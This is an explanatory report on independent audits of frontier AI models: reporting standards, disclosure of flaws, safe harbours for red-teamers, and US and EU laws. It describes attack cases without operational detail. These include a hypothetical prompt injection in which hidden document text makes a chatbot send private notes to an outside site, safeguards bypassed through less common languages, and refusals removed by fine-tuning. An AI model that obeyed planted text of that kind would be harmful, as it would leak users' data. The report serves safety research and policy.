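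CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on servers it controlled, and warned that tests through Z.ai's service or another host might give different results. It used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to serve the same one to customers. To rule out a faulty setup, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. Mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

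Running a separate copy of a model is not always practical. The security company Irregular ran one for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 processors, each of which could hold all of gpt-oss-120b.

An auditor should state which model file she tested, at what precision, with which settings, instructions and filters, and on whose servers. A hospital that uses a hosted model needs a test of that service, repeated whenever the host changes it.

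### Acting on a finding without a recall

Several parties can limit the harm after an auditor discloses a fault in an open model. The developer can slow its spread by stopping downloads, and can publish a better version to attract users away from it. Sites such as Hugging Face can remove the model and any copies they recognise. Hosting companies have the most control over their own customers' use of the model, because they can add a filter, watch for abuse or withdraw it.

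Besides restricting what their own agencies buy, governments may try to control which models leave the country. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, although Brand and Lambert note that open-source technologies would get approval automatically.

None of these measures affects a copy on a private computer. Reducing the harm from those copies is left to people who may not work in AI. For example, a software company can fix a flaw before someone uses the model to exploit it, and a DNA supplier can check what its customers order.

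## Reporting audit results and disclosing flaws

A system card might include a sentence like "An external partner evaluated the model for biological risks and identified no significant concerns." The partner could have spent six weeks attacking the finished product, or an afternoon asking an early version textbook questions. Readers can't tell which, or what the partner would have considered significant.

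Brundage and colleagues found that many system cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods. Some don't name the evaluators.

### What an audit report should contain

In the reports that Brundage and colleagues propose, the auditor states what she examined, what she left out and why, and how much assurance her work supports. She then gives her conclusions, any reservations, her reasoning and her recommendations. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. In practice, readers need at least the following:

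| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Claim | The exact statement tested, and the result that would have disproved it |
| Version | The model, filters, instructions and tools, and whether customers receive the same ones |
| Access | What the auditor could see and do, and which requests the developer refused |
| Time | The dates and working days, and whether the model changed during them |
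| Methods | The tasks, grading and human comparison, and any changes to a published test |
| Effort | The testers' skills, the number of attempts and the computing budget |
| Negative results | Every test, including those that found nothing, broke or gave no clear answer |
| Uncertainty | Margins of error, and disagreements about what the results mean |
| Conflicts of interest | Who chose and paid the auditor, their other business together, and who could edit the report |
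| Expiry | The changes that would void the finding |

Rewritten to this standard, the sentence from the system card becomes a paragraph (the details are also invented):

> From 1 to 21 October, four of our employees at Example Audits tested whether version 3 of the public chatbot gives correct, specific instructions for making any of 20 pathogens. They could query the model with and without its filters. The developer refused our requests to fine-tune it and to see internal test results. Two biologists and two specialists in manipulating chatbots made 6,000 attempts in English, 100 for each of 60 goals. With the filters on, six attempts succeeded. The developer changed the filter on 16 October, after which those six attempts and 500 new ones all failed. The biologists agreed on 94% of the answers that both graded. An attacker with more time might still get past the filter. We did not test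 images, other languages, or whether the instructions would help a novice in a laboratory. The developer chose us and paid us $400,000. We have no other business with it. The developer removed the pathogens' names from this summary and changed nothing else. These results no longer apply if the developer changes the model, the filter or the chatbot's tools.

The original sentence could describe this same audit, if the developer no longer considered the six successes significant after changing the filter. Readers of the longer version can disagree with that judgment, and they can see that the retest was too small. Six successes in 6,000 attempts is a rate of 0.1%, and at that rate 500 new attempts would all fail about 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). The new filter might therefore block little beyond the six known attempts.

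The list of limits matters because people tend to assume an audit proves more than it does. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance.

### How much developers report

When outsiders assess an AI system, the public usually learns about it from the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the people or organisations that carried them out. Evaluators sometimes publish fuller accounts, if their contracts allow it. Brundage and colleagues cite analyses that found reporting quality had declined over time. They acknowledge that some details are too dangerous to publish, but believe this explains only part of what is missing. Their account rests partly on their own experience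 in the field, which they relied on where they had no published sources.

There is more systematic evidence for chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting these tests after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM covers benchmarks, but not red-teaming or trials with human participants. It has 28 criteria, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test, in six groups:

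- the threat the test is relevant to;
- how the testers built and graded it;
- how they drew out the model's abilities;
- how the model performed;
- how people, or some other comparison, performed;
- how the developer interpreted the results.

A report gets one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. All the information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

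McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample text for developers to imitate. In one sample, the threat is a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. In another, the developer registers a threshold with an outside body before running a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60%, the level science undergraduates reach, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence of that skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping someone in a laboratory, so the developer would then have to test further.

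STREAM scores how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could run a badly flawed test, describe it fully and get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. A high score means outsiders have enough information to find any flaws themselves.

### Three reports compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the developers could not have followed it. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. On their best-reported tests, the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

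For 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully, so the companies could improve a lot by copying one another. On a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, Google gave margins of error but no human scores, while the other two companies did the reverse. No report met the other seven criteria. None included a sample question, described fully how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

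The missing details could change how a reader understands the results. Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not that it was near expert level. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, which made the model look better by comparison.

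OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to choose one correct answer. The test's creators later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The recommendation hadn't been published when OpenAI reported its results, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference. It did clearly explain a similar change to another test.

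Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions about biological weapons and how to turn a biological agent into a weapon. Without a sample question, readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure.

All three researchers also helped write STREAM, so they were judging reports by their own idea of good practice. To limit bias, two of them independently scored most tests, all three discussed the disagreements, and they sent the results to the companies for comment. The reports they chose were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their leading models, or too little about these tests to compare.

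### What developers of open models report

Developers of open models report even less about the risks specific to open weights. In October 2025, Casper and colleagues identified the ten organisations whose models people had downloaded most from Hugging Face, among those that had released a general-purpose text model that year. They then read the documentation for each organisation's most popular 2025 model:

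| Safeguard | Models whose documentation mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Tests of tampered versions | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Release in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace the model and its copies | 0 of 10 |

Even the top row is less impressive than it looks, because the documentation for two of its six models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, gave the subject three sentences or fewer. Some of the others described safety work late in training, which may protect less well against tampering than filtering the original data. The documents for four models, including Z.AI's GLM-4.5, mentioned none of the five safeguards.

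Casper and colleagues warn against using the table as a scorecard. A developer may have used a safeguard without reporting it, and the researchers did not judge whether the reported safeguards worked. They also left out general measures, such as the separate filter models that some of these companies publish. The survey predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, so it does not show whether reporting improved with the more capable open models of 2026.

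Poor reporting is a bigger problem for open models because the people who download them make safety decisions that a closed model's developer would normally make. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model needs to know whether the model will still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. If the developer ran that test and didn't publish the result, the hospital has to repeat the test or guess.

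### Publishing results without spreading hazards

Some details that readers of an audit report need could also help an attacker. A sample question about weapons and its correct answer might contain part of the instructions for making one. A full account of how testers made an open model more dangerous would let others do the same. Publishing test questions can also contaminate the test for later models.

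STREAM lets developers withhold dangerous details if they show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented question about modifying a pathogen. The published version hides the pathogen, the modification and the laboratory steps, but keeps the form of the task, the rough length of the hidden passages and a note that the question is of about average difficulty for the test. Readers can therefore still judge how demanding the test is.

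For whole audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest producing several versions of the same report. The company's board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. Other employees and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, with the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair. If the company and the auditor disagreed about a redaction, they would go to arbitration or to a body that sets audit standards. METR has already done part of this by reading the unredacted version of a safety document and commenting publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

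An outside body's statement about the hidden passages of an audit report is more or less reassuring depending on its wording. "We have seen the full results" means only that someone else has read them. If the outside body says "Nothing in the hidden passages would weaken the published conclusion", it tells readers what they most need to know and stakes its reputation on the answer. That wording also makes it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous.

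Tiered reports, which pair a public summary with a detailed version for selected readers, work less well for open models. Hospitals that install a model, companies that host it and programmers who modify it could all benefit from the detailed version, but there may be thousands of them, and sending it to them all would be almost the same as publishing it. The public summary therefore has to include whatever they need to use the model safely, such as which changes weakened its refusals, even if it leaves out the exact data and settings.

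### Testing without permission

People who have no contract with the developer find many of the flaws in AI systems. For instance, outside researchers have found that requests in less widely spoken languages can get past safeguards. This work often breaks the developer's terms of service, which forbid attempts to get around safeguards, whatever the reason.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney suspended the accounts of public-interest researchers. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did this most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether the generator copied other people's images. Replacing the accounts cost him hundreds of dollars. The paper gives few details of the other cases, to protect the researchers'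 anonymity, so readers can't check how common or how justified the suspensions were.

Researchers also face legal risks. A US company could sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. Longpre et al. report that, in their colleagues' experience, these risks lead some people to study milder problems or share their findings only with personal contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations with people who decided to do the research anyway, so it misses anyone who was put off entirely.

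Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises:

- A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws.
- A technical safe harbour is a promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and to restore any that the company suspends by mistake.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also avoid disrupting the service or looking at other people's data. The company could not be the only judge of who had acted in good faith.

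A company can give up its own right to sue, but it can't protect anyone from prosecution. Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce illegal images may commit a crime if it does. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidance for such cases and, where appropriate, to change the law.

### What companies offer

Protections for researchers have improved since early 2024 but remain uneven. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, although the scope of this extension was not entirely clear. At the time, Meta and Anthropic protected only traditional security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts, and reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

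In 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, introduced a standard promise for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support researchers if somebody else does (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). The US Department of Justice has had a policy since 2022 against charging people for good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said that policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. A researcher who persuades a chatbot to describe how to make a weapon hasn't broken into anything, so it is unclear whether the work counts as security research.

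OpenAI and Anthropic keep tighter control of outside testing. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects members of its red-teaming network from applicants and then commissions their work, which may take as little as five to ten hours a year. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic tells researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. It supports their right to publish but asks them to give notice and coordinate the timing.

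The rule that researchers do only the minimum needed to prove a flaw fits AI models less well than ordinary software, where one successful break-in proves a vulnerability. One bad answer proves that a model can fail, but an auditor may need thousands of attempts to learn how often it fails. A researcher who made those attempts could reasonably wonder whether the policy still protected her.

### Would a safe harbour protect bad actors?

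A person caught asking for weapons instructions could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that a legal safe harbour protects only people who follow its rules, whoever they are. Someone who kept a flaw secret, sold it or used it would lose the protection, and anything already illegal would stay illegal. This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour, because a terrorist is unlikely to fear a lawsuit over terms of service, so a company gives up little by promising not to sue honest researchers.

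Protecting researchers' accounts is harder because the company has to decide whether to suspend someone before it knows what they will do. If it waits and is wrong, a dangerous person may already have the answer. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that researchers and malicious users are hard to tell apart, and they suggest two ways to reduce the problem. Universities and nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility if those researchers misuse their accounts. Or the company could suspend accounts as usual but offer a prompt, transparent appeal, ideally with independent reviewers.

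Vetted accounts are better than ordinary ones for testing how a model responds to dangerous biology questions, since someone has already checked who is asking and a sudden suspension would ruin the study. They are a poor way to test account monitoring because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, special treatment for the testers would undermine such a test. A researcher who wants to know how quickly a company catches a suspicious user needs an ordinary account, and a way to get it back if the company suspends it.

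Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours, but only for people who follow established good practice, and without creating a "liability gap". For example, a researcher who carelessly exposed patients' records should presumably still be liable to those patients. A promise from the AI company not to sue the researcher would not prevent the patients from suing.

Researchers who study open models don't risk having an account suspended, because they don't need one. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason so many red-teaming studies use Llama models. But these researchers still face legal risks. The Llama 2 licence ended a user's right to the model if they used its outputs in intellectual property litigation. Meta could also, at its discretion, revoke researchers' right to use the model.

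### One flaw in a closed system and an open model

Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text in a document can make a chatbot send a user's private notes to a stranger's website. If the chatbot is a closed product, she reports the flaw to its developer. She includes the document, the date, the model version and the number of attempts that worked, because the product may change before anyone tries to reproduce the flaw.

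The developer reproduces the flaw and blocks the chatbot from sending data to unknown websites. Because the chatbot runs on the developer's servers, the fix protects every user at once, including those who never hear about the problem. The researcher tests the fix, waits until the agreed 90 days have passed and publishes the details, which by then are of little use for attacking that product.

When a researcher reports a flaw to a chatbot's developer, one organisation can fix the product she tested, but it might ignore her or disagree that the behaviour is a flaw. Other companies' chatbots may have the same weakness, since attacks often work on more than one model, and the developer has no duty under this arrangement to warn its competitors.

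Suppose the flaw is in an open model. The developer publishes a corrected version, but a hospital uses a copy that a software firm fine-tuned for medical notes and that runs on a hosting company's servers. The developer may not know that any of them use its model. For the correction to reach the hospital, the firm has to repeat its fine-tuning, the host has to install the result, and the hospital has to check that it still handles patients' records properly. Casper and colleagues note that these long supply chains, which often cross national borders, also make it harder to decide who is responsible for any harm.

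If the researcher tries to warn everyone privately before she publishes, the details may leak. If she tells 200 hosts and software firms, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Even if nobody leaks, some copies of the model will still have the flaw after 90 days, or after a year.

She may do better to publish in two steps. She could first tell the developer and the largest hosts, and soon afterwards issue a public warning that names the affected versions and explains how to stop the chatbot from contacting unknown websites, which the hospital can do immediately, without waiting for new weights. She would hold back the working document for longer so that slower organisations have time to act. The warning will still give attackers a hint about where to look, and some users will never see it. A hosting site could reach more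 of them by attaching the warning to the model's page and to every derivative it can identify.

Secrecy matters less for a prompt that gets an open model to answer dangerous questions. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can already remove its refusals by fine-tuning, so they gain little from the prompt. The prompt is more useful to people who use the model through a hosting company and can't retrain it, so researchers should give hosting companies time to filter the prompt before publishing it.

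## What laws require of audits, and who checks the auditors

A law can require a developer to test whether its chatbot helps people make pathogens without requiring it to let any outsider check the work. The main laws on highly capable AI models mostly impose this kind of duty, a duty to evaluate. Under a duty to be audited, the developer must also hire an independent party to examine whether it complied with the law. Illinois requires such audits, but they don't begin until 2028.

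| Regime | Main developers covered | What they must do | Independent audit | Starts | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Evaluate and attack the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Not required, but the code of practice usually calls for outside evaluators | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
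| California, SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models | Not required | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | Probably not required | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same | Much the same | Every year | January 2028 for the framework and audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
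| White House Accord | Six US companies that signed | Set up internal controls and a board committee | Promised | September 2026 | None |

### Europe, California and New York

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Developers may do this themselves, but those that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must usually also bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them "appropriate" access. Developers can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The evaluators test the model but don't audit whether the developer kept its other promises.

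Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Evaluation by appointed experts could become the strongest outside check in any of these regimes, because the developer neither chooses nor pays them. However, the Commission does not have to examine every model, so a developer may never face such an evaluation.

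California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that it used none.

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), but accounts differ on whether it requires an audit. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that New York requires one independent audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds nothing in California or New York law that resembles Illinois's audit duty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts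 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) also treat the audit as Illinois's addition. The law firms are probably right, and the Daily Herald's version of the Capitol News Illinois story does not include the claim about New York.

### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with certain weapons, by acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or by evading control.

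From 2028, each large developer must publish a framework that describes its danger thresholds, its safeguards, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages models deployed internally. Every year, it must also hire an auditor to check whether it "substantially complied" with these requirements. The auditor must have experience with technical experts in AI safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

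The auditor's report must explain any important departures from the requirements, assess the developer's internal controls, describe the audit methods and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and material that affects security or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can.

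These rules would prevent some of the problems with voluntary audits, because a developer can't end the audits after a damaging report or keep the whole report private. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business like the one between Accenture and Anthropic would disqualify an auditor. The Act gives auditors "all materials reasonably necessary" but doesn't expressly mention tests of the model or private interviews with staff. The developer can make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. State officials, too, are entitled only to a redacted report.

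Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that gives novices "significant" help with pathogens. The auditor can check that staff tested the model, compared the result with this threshold and published a summary. She doesn't have to judge whether the threshold is sensible or the tests were good. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass more easily than one that set strict rules and broke one of them.

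An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill lists a missed audit among the violations punishable by a fine. According to Latham & Watkins, the final Act caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a company that cared only about money might save nothing by commissioning such a thorough audit instead of paying the first fine. But the Act doesn't require AAL-2, and a cheaper audit might satisfy it. Bad publicity and the larger fines for repeated violations also give companies reasons to comply.

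### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement.

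The Accord applies to companies more than a year before the first Illinois audits, and its signatories include several leading developers. But it is voluntary, and a signatory that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty.

### How five audits could meet a standard and still be poor

The usefulness of a legally required audit depends on the standard the auditor applies. Crime laboratories are a cautionary example. Many use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret DNA samples that mix material from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the evidence fits two explanations, such as that a suspect's DNA is in the mixture or that it isn't. Prosecutors can present this ratio at a criminal trial.

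A laboratory must test the software before using it on real cases. The ASB 018 standard, published in 2020, sets requirements for these tests. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treated the tests as audits and compared five public reports with the standard. The reports came from four laboratories, all using STRmix. Where a requirement was ambiguous, the researchers chose the most permissive reading.

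All five audits could be read as compliant, but all fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve:

- An analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can make the software's answer wrong. Two laboratories tested the software with the true number instead. In another laboratory's tests, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples.
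- The reports often didn't define acceptable performance. One found false negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software had performed "as expected".
- Some tests were very small. One laboratory checked whether repeated runs gave consistent answers on a single four-person mixture, while another used eight samples.
- No laboratory used the failures it found to rule out particular kinds of DNA sample, although setting such limits was a main purpose of the exercise.

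Jin and colleagues trace these problems to the wording of the standard. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, which they can do with hardly any testing. It defines the system as software and hardware, leaving out the analyst. It also calls for samples that represent a laboratory's real cases but doesn't require the laboratory to describe those cases in writing, so an outsider has nothing to compare the samples with.

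A weak standard can do more harm than no standard, because compliance makes a poor audit look reliable. In one federal case involving DNA-analysis software, a judge counted compliance with the validation standard ASB 018 and other guidance in favour of admitting the software's results.

The study shows what the standard permits, but not how often laboratories do poor work. Three of the audits predate the standard, and only one was presented as following it. A strict inspector might reject some of them. STRmix's developers say that 91 US laboratories use it, so five reports are a small sample, and the laboratories seem to have shared a reporting template. Two of the researchers frequently testify as experts in cases involving such software. The examples still establish the main point, since anyone can compare the standard's wording with the reports.

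AI laws contain similar wording. Illinois requires a framework that "describes how" a developer approaches its thresholds and use of third parties, but sets no minimum number of tests or days of access. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do each task, the minimum they must do, and which steps must come first. For the claim about pathogens, a standard could require the developer to register a numerical threshold before testing, and the auditor to repeat some tests and report whether the model passed. The standard wouldn't have to set the threshold or choose the test.

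### California's rules for auditors

Two California laws signed on September 9, 2026 deal with the auditors themselves. Neither makes an AI developer hire one.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law on independent verification organisations, which are auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing these organisations and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must demonstrate their competence and propose their own tests and methods. The organisations may accept market-rate fees from a developer, but must not depend on that developer for their operations or management.

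Under an earlier version of the bill, a state commission would have set minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law drops the commission. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law a voluntary, flexible framework.

SB 813 also affects lawsuits. If someone claims that an AI system harmed them, a court can consider whether an audit followed a standard identified under the law, although the audit doesn't settle the case. This gives developers a reason to commission audits voluntarily. It also creates a danger, already seen with DNA software, that a court will give weight to a poor audit because it met a standard.

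The other law creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct certain AI audits. SB 813 defines these as audits of the controls a system needs to comply with state law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules, and the state accountancy board would investigate complaints about them.

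Registration makes auditors easier to identify and punish, but it is weak evidence of skill. An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a company until 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

### An auditor of auditors

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. Firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets must register with it. The board sets auditing standards, subject to government approval. It also inspects a selection of audits and can fine or bar auditors.

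Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit body for AI. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities, so that an organisation qualified to test biological risks wouldn't automatically qualify to inspect data centre security. Separately, companies, donors, investors and insurers would pay for public assessments of how good the audits are.

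An inspector from such a body might choose one pathogen audit from the previous year. She would read the auditor's working papers, repeat some of the tests, and check whether the evidence supported the conclusion and whether the report left out any findings. An auditor who knew this could happen would have less reason to please the developer.

California will have some parts of this system, including registration, complaints and penalties, but neither its law nor the Illinois Act sets up routine inspections of completed audits. The Illinois Act also doesn't create a body to accredit or inspect auditors. It protects their working papers from public records requests if the state obtains them, but doesn't require auditors to hand them over. Without them, officials would find it hard to tell whether an audit found no problems because the company had none or because the auditor was careless.

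### Cost, capture and timing

Industry groups have objected to the cost of regulating audits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was concerned that AI auditing is still developing and that audits are expensive, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed TechCA, another industry association, as an opponent of a 2025 version of AB 1405. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the state's estimate that running an earlier version of the auditor scheme would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year.

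Cost is a weak objection to requiring basic audits of the companies that Illinois covers. The duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the top estimate for a basic (AAL-1) audit, $600,000, is 0.12% of that. Cost is a bigger problem for auditors. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided free. Few small nonprofits could pay that themselves, and expensive registration could leave the market to large consultancies that also sell other services to developers.

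A more serious danger is capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator. AI companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models, so a standards body will almost certainly have to consult them. SB 813 requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may expose one another's excuses, but they also share an interest in easy tests. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Their support suggests that neither expects the audits to be intolerable, though it doesn't prove that the law is weak.

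A body like the PCAOB could be captured by the industry it oversees. Longer waiting periods between jobs, funding that no single company controls and published inspection results would reduce that risk. The earlier text of Illinois's bill includes part of this funding model by charging large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, but each company still selects and pays its own auditor. Expanding this charge into the audit levy described earlier would address that conflict of interest more directly than another disclosure rule.

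The timing objection is partly right. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI companies. The first audits may begin in January 2028, and California must finish its criteria for verification organisations by the same month. If regulators rush to adopt today's tests, companies may keep passing them after researchers have found better ones.

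Waiting for the science to settle would also be a mistake. Auditors can check whether a company ran its promised tests, kept the results or overruled its safety staff without a perfect measure of biological risk. Regulators could set firm rules now on independence, record-keeping and reporting, and require auditors to justify their choice of tests. They could then revise the technical standards regularly, as SB 813 already requires for its criteria.

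### How the laws treat open weights

The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, but the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Developers of highly capable open models must therefore meet the same evaluation requirements as developers of closed ones. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but for an open model this would only stop official downloads.

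Illinois law makes no exception for open weights. Publishing them counts as deployment, which the law defines to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get from public sources, but other foundation models don't count as public sources. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion merely because an earlier open model gives the same instructions.

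The $500 million threshold exempts universities, charities and most start-ups from the annual audit, so the direct burden on them is small, though critics worry that such laws will discourage open development. However, a smaller company could release weights as dangerous as those of a much richer competitor. In Illinois, a smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not the results of any tests for catastrophic risk.

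The audit's timing also suits closed models better. It is annual and doesn't have to happen before a release, so an auditor might not discover skipped tampering tests until months after the developer had published a model's weights. A more useful rule would require an independent check of those tests before publication, at least for models near a danger threshold, although it would delay some releases.

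Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computing that trained the original. This sensibly exempts a hospital that adapts a model to its records. It also exempts someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards, such as its refusals of harmful requests, because doing so takes far less computing than the threshold.

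The Illinois Act is less clear. Its computing threshold counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. On a broad reading, a hospital chain with over $500 million in revenue might become a "large frontier developer" by fine-tuning a downloaded model. Legislators probably didn't intend this, and a narrower reading would count only companies that did the original training themselves. State guidance could settle the question before 2028, so that hospitals don't avoid open models for fear of a duty meant for the companies that build them.
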